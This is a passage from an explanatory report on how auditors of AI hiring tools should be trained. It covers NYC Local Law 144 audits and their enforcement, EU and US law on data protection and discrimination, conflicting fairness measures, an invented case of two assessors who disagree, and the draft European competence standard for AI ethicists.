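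Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the extreme assumption that all of those applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share was 28%. These figures show how often a reassuring ratio depended on applicants whose race or sex the auditor didn't know, but they don't show that the tools were discriminating.

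### What pooled results hide

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of work. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Combining data helps when each employer has few applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses.

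*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average across positions can conceal disparities in individual ones. The researchers obtained records of about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines require. In 10.6% of the positions they could test, the algorithm's disadvantage to Black applicants was statistically significant and the ratio fell below the four-fifths mark. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions.

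In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana explained that the average across jobs can look balanced even if a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The study is also missing data, since about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Its records predate the enforcement of Local Law 144, but an auditor who pools jobs under that law could make the same mistake.

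Counting everyone above the median can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose the CV-screening tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 80 of them are women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.67.

### One problem or at least seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

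According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the ones with duplicated results. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, and the state auditors may have been stricter than a court would be. Still, the difference between one possible violation and 17 is large for two reviews of the same companies. All 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit, so neither review would have caught an employer that had published nothing.

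The department relied on complaints for those employers. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department also had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

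In its reply, the department said that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak if most complaints never reach the department. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to train staff to handle complaints, track each complaint, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools.

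The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

The department has since gained a more active leader and more money. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes larger budgets, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy Levine set out in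 the autumn emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The department also enforces rules on prices, subscriptions and much else, so only part of the new capacity will go to hiring tools. The city's AI oversight has gaps elsewhere too. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete list of the AI tools its own agencies use. There seem to have been no public reports of a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026, and it is too early to say whether enforcement has improved.

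### Which of the causes training could fix

| Cause | What training could change | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow legal test, limited to race and sex and often to the median score | Auditors could learn to go beyond the minimum and test each job at the employer's real cut-off | An amended law that also covers characteristics such as age and disability |
| Employers' discretion over whether the law applies | Staff who misread the rules would classify their tools correctly | A duty to register each tool and its audit with the city before use |
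| Poor data | Auditors would report ranges and reject random scores | Better collection of applicants' answers, and rules for test data |
| Weak procedure | Helpline staff would recognise these complaints, and reviewers would know how to use the workbook | A complaint category in the helpline's system, and regular test calls |
| Unused expertise | Reviewers would know when a question was beyond them | A rule that says when they must consult the technology office |

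The strongest evidence for training is the comparison of the 32 companies. The two teams worked under the same law and reviewed the same companies, so neither the narrow test nor employers' discretion explains why their results differed. Skill probably explains part of the gap, since a reviewer has to understand sampling and independence to see what is wrong with an audit. But the state auditors may also have spent more time on each company, and the city's reviewers had not used their own workbook. Training would do little good if managers then gave reviewers too little time for each audit.

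Training can do least about employers' discretion, because a lawyer who understands the three-part test is better able to advise a client on how to avoid meeting it. Training also can't supply the missing answers about race and sex, although a skilled auditor will stop reporting 0.85 as if it were certain.

### Why a yearly audit is not continuous assessment

Under Local Law 144, an employer can rely on an audit for a year from its date. If the tool is updated during that year, no one has to repeat the audit, so the employer's website still shows the old version's ratio while the new version ranks applicants.

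The next audit may miss the change as well. In the invented example, suppose the large employer's impact ratio is 0.90 for nine months, then an update lowers it to 0.76 for the last three. With the same number of applicants each month, the ratio for the whole year is 0.865, which is above both the four-fifths mark and the monitoring plan's threshold of 0.85, although women have been at a serious disadvantage since the update. The monthly ratio would have fallen below the plan's threshold in the tenth month.

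Local Law 144 also requires only the measurement, so an employer could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.6 every year without looking for the cause.

A yearly audit would be more useful as a check on ongoing assessment. The auditor could recalculate a few of the employer's monthly ratios from the original records, look for untested updates, and find out what the responsible person did each time a figure crossed the threshold.

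## The law an assessor needs to know

An employer can meet every requirement of New York City's hiring law and still discriminate unlawfully. Several laws often apply to the same decision, so it makes sense to organise legal training around the decisions assessors make at work.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, but data protection and discrimination law already apply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with the Act's technical requirements as only a first level of conformity, because labour and anti-discrimination law also apply.

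### Whether the assessor may inspect a person's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, needs a lawful reason for each use and may use no more data than the purpose requires. A *processor* handles data for a controller and follows its instructions.

In the invented example, each employer is normally the controller of its applicants' CVs, and the provider of the CV-screening tool is its processor. Suppose an engineer at the provider is looking for CVs where the tool missed part of the work history. If the employers have instructed the provider to check the tool's quality, she can compare a sample of CVs with what the tool extracted. She doesn't need the applicants' photographs, and she can't keep the CVs to train the next model just because she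 already has them.

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, but it also obliges controllers to deal with the risks their systems create. Untrained assessors often assume that they may read anything their password opens, while others refuse to open any record. According to *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, the duty to deal with risks continues after deployment, so a controller whose system becomes less accurate must keep the decline from harming people. A file without names may still contain personal data. The same text gives the hypothetical example of a hospital whose medical images are anonymous until someone invents a way to extract personal data from them.

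The GDPR has stricter rules for some personal data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex is not on this list, so the employer can calculate an impact ratio for women from ordinary personal data. A ratio by ethnic group needs a further legal basis. Until July 2026, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this legal basis to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, gives as one reason that deployers' actions can also cause bias.

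The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data, control who sees them and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and it may not give anyone else access to them.

Because of the ban on sharing, the employer cannot send the provider a list of applicants with their ethnic groups. The provider can send back the rankings from the old and new versions of the tool, and the employer can calculate the ratios itself. The employer can then share the totals if they are large enough that nobody could recognise an individual.

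Orrick notes that the change does not require anyone to test for bias. Article 4a also does not cover criminal convictions, which fall under a separate GDPR rule, so the provider could not use it to investigate the mixed-up convictions.

### Whether a difference between groups may be unlawful

*Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The update that gave more weight to unbroken employment could be indirect discrimination, because women leave work to care for children more often than men do.

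An impact ratio can show a disadvantage but not whether the employer can justify it. Under US federal law, the employer has to show that its method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, it can lose if it refused to adopt an effective alternative that would have disadvantaged fewer people. In the EU, the employer needs a legitimate aim and a method that is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. A delivery company could probably justify requiring a driving licence, even if fewer women than men had one. Employers using the CV tool would find it much harder to justify marking applicants down for a two-year gap, unless they could show that people with gaps do the job less well.

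The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted to help them decide which differences deserved attention. EU law sets no fixed ratio.

In the example, the large employer's ratio was 0.90 before the update. Over ten months at that ratio, it would invite 27% of 10,000 women and 30% of 10,000 men. That passes the four-fifths test, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. If the gap remains within each kind of job and the employer cannot justify its method, the method may be unlawful even at 0.90. Reverting the update would undo the recent harm but would not settle whether the earlier method was lawful.

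Untrained assessors tend to treat a ratio of 0.8 as the legal limit. An engineer may then try to raise a ratio of 0.76 by adding points to every woman's score. US federal law forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex or race, and EU law allows measures in favour of an under-represented sex only within narrow limits. Removing the extra weight on unbroken employment is safer because it changes the criterion for everyone.

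If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, the four-fifths rule will lose its official status at the agency, but the ban on unjustified disparate impact will remain. Congress wrote that ban into federal law in 1991, and applicants can sue under it themselves.

### Whether an update creates new duties

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. Under Article 25, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification to it. A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The new provider takes on all the provider's obligations. The original provider normally has to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing.

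A change can be a substantial modification only if the initial assessment did not foresee it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this rule to a case much like the invented one. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then starts using the tool to consider existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the initial assessment. Four smaller changes are harder to classify.

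| Change | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The tool affects a broader group of people, though nothing in it has changed |
| HR retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The risk may change without any new code or data |
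| The supplier replaces the underlying model | The tool's accuracy changes significantly |

Whether a later change needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote in the initial one. For example, if the provider planned for yearly retraining and assessed its effects, the retraining may not need a new assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment.

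Untrained assessors tend to judge an update by how much code has changed. In the invented example, the manager who ranked existing staff for redundancy changed no code, but used the tool for a purpose the provider had never assessed. Whether this makes the retailer a provider is arguable, because the definition requires a change to the AI system, and a typed instruction may not count as one. The assessor doesn't have to settle this question, but should raise it before the manager acts on the ranking.

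Orrick writes that the new rules will cover tools already on the market in December 2027 only if someone "substantially modifie[s]" them, but the European Union's recital refers to any "significant change to the design". An assessor shouldn't assume the two tests are the same.

A new use may also require changes to a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, a document in which a deployer describes how it will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital using the CV-screening tool would need one. An ordinary retailer would not, but it would probably still need the GDPR's impact assessment for risky uses of personal data.

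Untrained staff may write the document before launch and then forget it. If the hospital had assessed the tool for hiring clerks and then began using it to hire nurses, it would have to update the document.

### Whether an event is reportable

One event can fall under several laws. When the CV-screening tool attaches one applicant's conviction to another's record, a recruiter may see a conviction she had no right to see. This is probably a personal data breach, which the controller normally has to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the controller has to tell them too. The same event may also be a serious incident under the AI Act, with a different deadline and a different authority. An untrained assessor may stop looking after finding one duty to report, and so miss the others.

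Another mistake is to wait for an incident before acting. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The fall to 0.76 could meet this test even if lawyers disagree about whether it was a serious incident.

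### What to record

Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* links each item an auditor should look for to an article of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board commissioned the checklist, but it does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. The items include a version history with the settings used in training, the people responsible at each stage, the thresholds for interpreting results, and the situations in which nobody should use the system. If an important document does not exist, the auditor records the justification for its absence.

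The AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A discrimination claim may take longer than that, but keeping every CV indefinitely would conflict with the GDPR. The employer can keep version numbers, dates and monthly totals for longer, and delete CVs on a schedule unless it needs them for a particular case.

Applicants may need the records too. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in that decision. An employer will struggle to do this if it did not record which version of the system ranked the applicant.

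Records also matter in *product liability*, the law that lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The EU's revised directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own later update introduced. If it fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured because of a faulty sepsis alert might have a claim, but an applicant who lost an interview would usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

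Untrained assessors often write down a legal conclusion, such as "The update is illegal", where a fact would be more useful. The conclusion may be wrong, and an opponent in court will quote it anyway. A factual statement, such as "The ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.76 after the update", helps the engineer, the lawyer and the court. Deleting an unwelcome finding is much worse than describing it badly.

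### What the assessor may tell others

Assessors see trade secrets, source code and personal data. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, certification bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it afterwards. Private assessors usually sign a confidentiality agreement as well.

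Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees and contractors from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They may go to an authority without telling their employer first. If they go to the press, the directive protects them only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

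In the invented example, if an engineer's managers refuse to report the fall in the impact ratio, she could send the authority the two ratios and the date of the update. She should not attach 2,000 CVs, because the authority can understand the problem without them. Some untrained assessors believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids any report, and others believe that whistleblower law protects whatever they publish.

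### Where US law differs

The US relies more on older laws, state laws and lawsuits than on a single AI statute. For example, in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed job applicants to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. A provider that sells the same tool in the US and in a place with a single AI statute therefore cannot rely on one set of legal advice for both.

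| Question | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting personal data | The GDPR covers most organisations | No general federal law; some states have one, and California's covers job applicants |
| Using data on ethnicity to test for bias | Allowed under strict conditions | Employers commonly ask applicants to volunteer it |
| Age discrimination at work | The law protects people of any age | Federal law protects people aged 40 and over |
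| Responsibility for a biased hiring tool | The employer, with extra duties for the provider under the AI Act | The employer, and possibly the supplier as its agent |
| Updating a recruitment tool | A substantial modification can require a new assessment | No general federal equivalent |
| Injury caused by faulty software | The revised directive treats software as a product | Mostly state law, and courts differ on when software is a product |
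| Whistleblowing about AI | One directive covers breaches of the AI Act | Separate federal and state laws, with different limits |

### How much law to teach, and when to call a lawyer

Training every assessor to answer all these questions would take years, and some answers would change in the meantime, as they did in July 2026. Even deciding whether a system is high-risk can be difficult. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, said the European Commission's draft classification guidelines require providers to exercise "sound and traceable legal judgment".

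But an assessor who has only learned to recognise legal terms may send every small difference between groups to the lawyer and wait for a reply while the harm continues. Training should therefore also teach assessors to do the urgent tasks without a lawyer: preserve evidence, stop unnecessary copying of personal data, work out who is the provider and who is the deployer, and note when the organisation learned of an event. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* aims for a similar level in data protection, since its learners have to identify problems, organise monitoring and propose interventions.

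The assessor should call a lawyer when:

- someone wants to use data on ethnicity, health or another specially protected characteristic;
- a difference between groups remains after the assessor has compared similar jobs;
- a deployer changes a system's purpose, or an update goes beyond what the initial assessment foresaw;
- an event may be reportable under any law;
- someone threatens a claim, or an authority asks for information;
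- a manager asks the assessor to delete or reword a finding.

Untrained assessors tend to call a lawyer too late, after they have copied the data or missed the deadline. Some companies involve lawyers to hide results. In the US, a company can often keep its communications with a lawyer out of court, but this privilege does not cover the underlying facts or justify delaying a repair.

The lawyer will also need help. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers whether the organisation's data protection officer has both legal and technical expertise, and whether specialists advise the officer on the AI involved.

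### What the law demands of assessors themselves

The amended AI Act sets requirements for four groups of people.

| Who | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of national authorities (Article 70) | "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing", along with data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks, standards and law | August 2025 |
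| Bodies that certify systems (Article 31) | "sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel" with experience of the relevant kinds of AI | August 2025 |
| People who oversee a high-risk system for a deployer (Article 26) | "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" | December 2027 for recruitment tools |
| Staff of providers and deployers (Article 4) | Their employer must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" | February 2025, in its present form since July 2026 |

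Few people have all the expertise that Article 70 lists, so most authorities will need a team. The Act requires enough staff with this expertise to be "permanently available", so an occasional consultant would not count. Each country must also review every year whether its authorities have the right skills and resources.

Article 31 requires certification bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, to be independent as well as competent. They may not help to design or sell the systems they examine, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They may hire outside experts but must understand the experts' work well enough to judge it themselves. These safeguards will not help applicants in the invented example, because the provider of the CV-screening tool will assess its own compliance. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only ones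 in the Act's list of high-risk uses that currently come under notified bodies.

Article 26 requires authority and support as well as training. A recruiter lacks authority if they can see that a ranking is wrong but may not overrule it, and lacks support if they have only ten seconds for each CV. The Act does not define how much of either is "necessary", so deployers will have to decide and be able to defend their decision.

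The duty in Article 4 is the broadest and the weakest. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have had to support the development of AI literacy, but not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller companies. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German platform that offers courses on AI, welcomed lawmakers' decision to adjust the duty rather than remove it. A short introductory course might satisfy Article 4, but it would not prepare anyone to investigate a fall in an impact ratio.

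None of the four provisions specifies a qualification or a minimum number of hours. Article 72 sets no competence requirement for the people who run a provider's monitoring, although they may be the first to notice a problem. A provider that wants competent assessors will have to set a higher standard than the law does.

### Whether legal training turns assessment into box-ticking

An assessor who has learned a list of duties may check whether the file is complete and forget to ask whether the system is harming anyone. The structure of the AI Act could encourage this. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* explains that a high-risk system is lawful under the Act once it meets the requirements, even if only narrowly. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a controller to weigh the rights at stake and interfere with them as little as it can. Galdon Clavell concedes that audits are also limited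 because they start from an existing system and do not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist.

Schnurr's hospital example shows how updating one AI system can make another less reliable, even if the update needs no new legal assessment. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward after surgery, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The supplier of the first system updates it in line with a plan it declared in advance, and its estimates improve. The update is probably not a substantial modification, so it probably needs no new legal assessment. But the second system now receives scores that differ from those its makers tested it on, and may give worse warnings although nobody has changed it. An assessor who asked only whether the update needed a new legal assessment would miss this risk.

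Legal training for assessors has to go beyond a checklist because the law itself requires judgment. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a system compliant but still dangerous must require the company to deal with the danger. Under discrimination law, someone has to judge whether an employer's reasons justify the disadvantage.

Checklists are still useful for things busy people forget, such as deletion dates and the second authority to notify. Punzi and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. Working with software developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, they turned the Act's technical requirements into questions meant to make developers think critically about a recruitment system. They have left empirical evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows whether the questions will make developers think harder or whether developers will just fill in answers.

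As an easy precaution, the assessor can write down the risk estimate before opening the legal checklist, and keep the two answers separate. For the CV-screening tool, the legal answer might be that the update was not a substantial modification. The risk estimate would still show that women at one employer were losing 25 top-ten places a month, and the provider would have to act on it.

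## The ethical training an assessor needs

Suppose the provider of the invented CV-screening tool has removed the weighting that caused the fall, and the large employer's impact ratio is back at 0.90. A gap remains within each kind of job because the tool favours applicants who have done similar work in the past two years, and more women than men have taken a career break. In the employer's records, people with recent experience are less likely to leave within three months, and the lawyers conclude that this justifies the criterion. The tool also saves money because recruiters study 600 CVs closely each month instead of 2,000, which takes 70 fewer hours at three minutes per CV.

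The law therefore allows the employer to keep the criterion, but someone still has to judge whether the employer should. People make such judgements with or without training, but training can help them notice more of what matters and explain how they reached their conclusion.

### What ethical judgement adds

An assessor first has to notice whom the system affects. The impact ratio covers only people who applied. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes two 2025 decisions in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job advertisements. Both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements. Women who never saw an advertisement are missing from the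 employer's records, so the impact ratio could be a perfect 1 even if hundreds of women didn't apply because they never saw it.

The assessor then has to decide which harms count. Losing an interview plainly does, but it is less clear whether an unsuitable applicant is harmed when software correctly rejects her and nobody reads the CV she spent an evening writing. Leaving this out of the assessment is also a judgement about what counts as harm.

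Weighing harms against benefits is hardest when many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. At the estimated rate, the tool attaches someone else's criminal conviction to about 170 applicants a year. Suppose the automatic record matching that causes this error also saves 7.3 million applicants a year two minutes of typing each. The time saved is about 243,000 hours, or 1,430 hours for each wrongly matched applicant. If the assessor simply adds up the time, automatic matching is worthwhile unless a wrong match is worse for the applicant than losing about 36 weeks of full-time work.

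Many people reject this way of reasoning, because nobody who has to type for two more minutes has a complaint as serious as someone who loses a job over a stranger's crime. Others reply that societies accept such trades all the time, for example by letting cars go faster than walking pace. The assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute to see that having staff confirm each conviction before a recruiter sees it would protect most of the 170 and burden everyone else very little.

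Finally, the assessor has to give reasons that others can examine. For example, the assessor might write that 170 people a year may lose a job through an error that a short check would catch. A manager can then question the number, the harm or the cost of the check, rather than only accept or ignore a judgment that the risk is "unacceptable".

### Four questions to ask

An assessor who asks about consequences, rights, fairness and consent is less likely to miss something than one who relies on a favourite question.

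| Tool | Question | What it brings out in the invented example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Who ends up better or worse off, and by how much? | How many new employees leave early, and how many hours recruiters save | Whether the same people always lose |
| Rights | Is there something nobody may do to this person, whatever others gain? | No applicant should carry another person's conviction | How to choose between two options that respect everyone's rights |
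| Fairness | Could the employer justify the difference to the people who do worse? | Women who took a break to care for a child rank lower | Harms that fall on everyone equally |
| Consent | Did people know about the system, and could they refuse? | Applicants received a notice, but refusing meant giving up the job | Harm to people who agreed because they had no alternative |

The answers can conflict, and no formula combines them. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises EU-funded researchers that an acceptable system should be consistent with both the ethical values of the communities where people use it and the rights of the individuals it affects. An assessor therefore has to find out what local people value, but their approval does not excuse a breach of someone's rights.

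### Fairness measures that conflict

"Fair" can mean several measurable things, and a tool often cannot achieve all of them. Suppose experienced recruiters read the 2,000 CVs without seeing the rankings and judge 430 of the 1,000 men and 370 of the 1,000 women suitable. Among both men and women, the tool gives top-ten places to 60% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

| Measure | Men | Women | Equal? |
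|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who get a place | 315 of 1,000 (31.5%) | 285 of 1,000 (28.5%) | No |
| Share of suitable applicants who get a place | 258 of 430 (60%) | 222 of 370 (60%) | Yes |
| Share of places that go to suitable applicants | 258 of 315 (82%) | 222 of 285 (78%) | No |

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable applicants who get a place, and *f* the share of unsuitable applicants who do. The group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Suppose *t* and *f* are the same for women and men but *p* differs. The selection rates can then be equal only if *t* equals *f*, which means that the tool cannot distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. The share of places that go to suitable applicants, which is *pt* divided by the selection rate, can be the same for both sexes only if *f*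 is zero, so that no unsuitable applicant gets a place.

Better engineering does not remove the conflict. If there were enough places, a tool that made no mistakes would select 43% of the men and 37% of the women, and the impact ratio would fall from the present 0.90 to 0.86.

The employer could change the criteria to aim for 300 places each for women and men. If about half of the people who gained or lost a place were suitable, a suitable woman would then have a 62% chance of a place and a suitable man 58%. Someone has to decide which inequality is easier to defend. They also have to ask what "suitable" means, because the recruiters in this example counted recent experience when they judged the CVs.

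In the EU, the draft standard prEN 18283 will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under the AI Act. It opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight still leave companies considerable power to decide these things themselves, so assessors should record which measure a company chose and why.

### How two trained assessors can disagree

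Leila and Jonas, two invented assessors with the same training, have to advise the large employer on whether to keep favouring recent experience. The provider's tests suggest that without this criterion women would get 300 of the 600 monthly places instead of 285. The employer fills 60 vacancies from those places, so the 15 extra places would mean one or two more jobs a month for women, or about 18 a year. The employer also expects that without the criterion two more new employees a month, or 24 a year, would leave within three months.

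Leila would keep the criterion. Removing it would give 18 jobs a year to women instead of men without creating any new ones, and 24 more people would start jobs that did not last. It also matters to her that suitable women and suitable men already have the same chance of a place. She would ask recruiters to read the CVs of low-ranked applicants with a career break, which would use up some of the 70 hours the tool saves.

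Jonas would remove it. An applicant who took time off to care for a child may face the same criterion at every employer that uses the tool, while a man who loses a place here will probably rank high elsewhere. Jonas doesn't find the equal 60% reassuring, because the recruiters had already counted recent experience as part of being suitable. He thinks the employer could reduce early departures by training people who return to work.

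They agree on the numbers and the law, but disagree about whether to judge one employer's decision by itself or as part of a pattern across 400 employers, and about whether recent experience is part of being suitable. Evidence could help with the second question, because the employer can find out whether people who return from a break catch up after some training. The first question is mostly about what an employer owes to people whom other employers also turn away.

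Such disagreement also occurs in official reviews. Mantelero warns that reviewers may assess very similar projects differently. A good record includes the reviewers' reasons, which are the most useful part and are lost if an organisation reports only a majority view or an average score.

| Entry | What the invented record contains |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the tool keep favouring work experience from the past two years? |
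| Agreed facts | 15 places and about 18 jobs a year for women; 24 more early departures a year; the lawyers consider the criterion lawful |
| Options | Keep it; remove it; keep it and read career-break CVs by hand |
| Leila's main reason | Removing it moves jobs between people and makes more of them end early |
| Jonas's main reason | The same people may lose at every employer that uses the tool |
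| What would change Leila's mind | Returners who receive two weeks' training stay as long as other new employees |
| What would change Jonas's mind | Inexperienced new employees cause serious accidents |
| Decision | The head of recruitment removes the criterion for office jobs and keeps it for warehouse jobs, where most early departures occur |
| Review | In six months, using departures and top-ten places for each kind of job |

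Both assessors should confirm that the record states their views fairly. The record should also make sense to an outsider, such as an applicant who ranked low because of a career break.

### The European standard for AI ethicists

The most detailed public description of the skills behind this kind of work is a draft European standard, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), which the standards body CEN circulated for comment as prEN 18274. It defines an AI ethicist as a professional competent to study, analyse and give guidance on ethical questions about AI, and sets out 11 competences in two groups.

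| Group | Competences |
|---|---|
| Governance | Awareness, education and training; stakeholder management; distinguishing ethical from legal concerns; communication; resource management |
| Life cycle of an AI system | Putting AI ethics into practice; assessing ethical and societal impact; ethics-based auditing; documentation and process quality; ethical reasoning; ethical mediation |

The draft states an intended result for each competence and lists the knowledge and skills it needs. For stakeholder management, ethicists must know how to map the people who have an interest in a system and which associations represent groups such as consumers, workers and children. They must also be able to negotiate and resolve conflicts between people with different interests. Candidates show knowledge through qualifications and experience, and skills by being able to do the tasks. A separate list of recommended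 attitudes applies to all 11 competences.

Under the draft, ethicists are primarily "advisors rather than judges". The organisation's leaders and the relevant stakeholders remain responsible for the final decision. An internal committee must carry out the moral deliberation, and ethicists may not do it alone. This makes it harder for managers to hand a difficult decision to an ethicist and then blame the ethicist, but it also lets managers ignore the advice. The draft requires a contract that protects the ethicist's independence, but it lets the organisation alone decide the ethicist's responsibilities, so a company could hire one and keep them away from its riskiest product.

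The draft sets no levels of proficiency. Someone who has practised ethical mediation for ten years and someone who has just learned the basics could both claim the competence, and an employer would have to find its own way to tell them apart. CEN intends the document to serve as a basis for certification, and any certification scheme will have to set a minimum level of proficiency.

In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the standard as published, under the number EN 18274:2026. It has been valid in Estonia since 17 August, according to *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), a page from the national standards body, EVS. The page links the standard to no EU directive or regulation, so organisations can adopt it voluntarily but cannot use it as a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.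 Guidance on training whole organisations in AI ethics was still in development in July.

### A mixed team and a short course

CEN's standard describes a person. Z-Inspection is a method for a team, and CertifAIEd is a course that prepares one person to assess.

The academic Roberto Zicari and others developed Z-Inspection in 2019. Its teams usually have 10 to 20 members, including technical and legal experts, ethicists, user representatives and people who know the field where the system is used. Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a European Commission page based on interviews with Zicari and two Dutch officials, describes three phases. The team first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on what to examine. It then works through scenarios of how people will use the system, identifies conflicts between values, and relates them to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy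 AI, which include human oversight, privacy and fairness. Finally, it makes recommendations, which can include continued monitoring.

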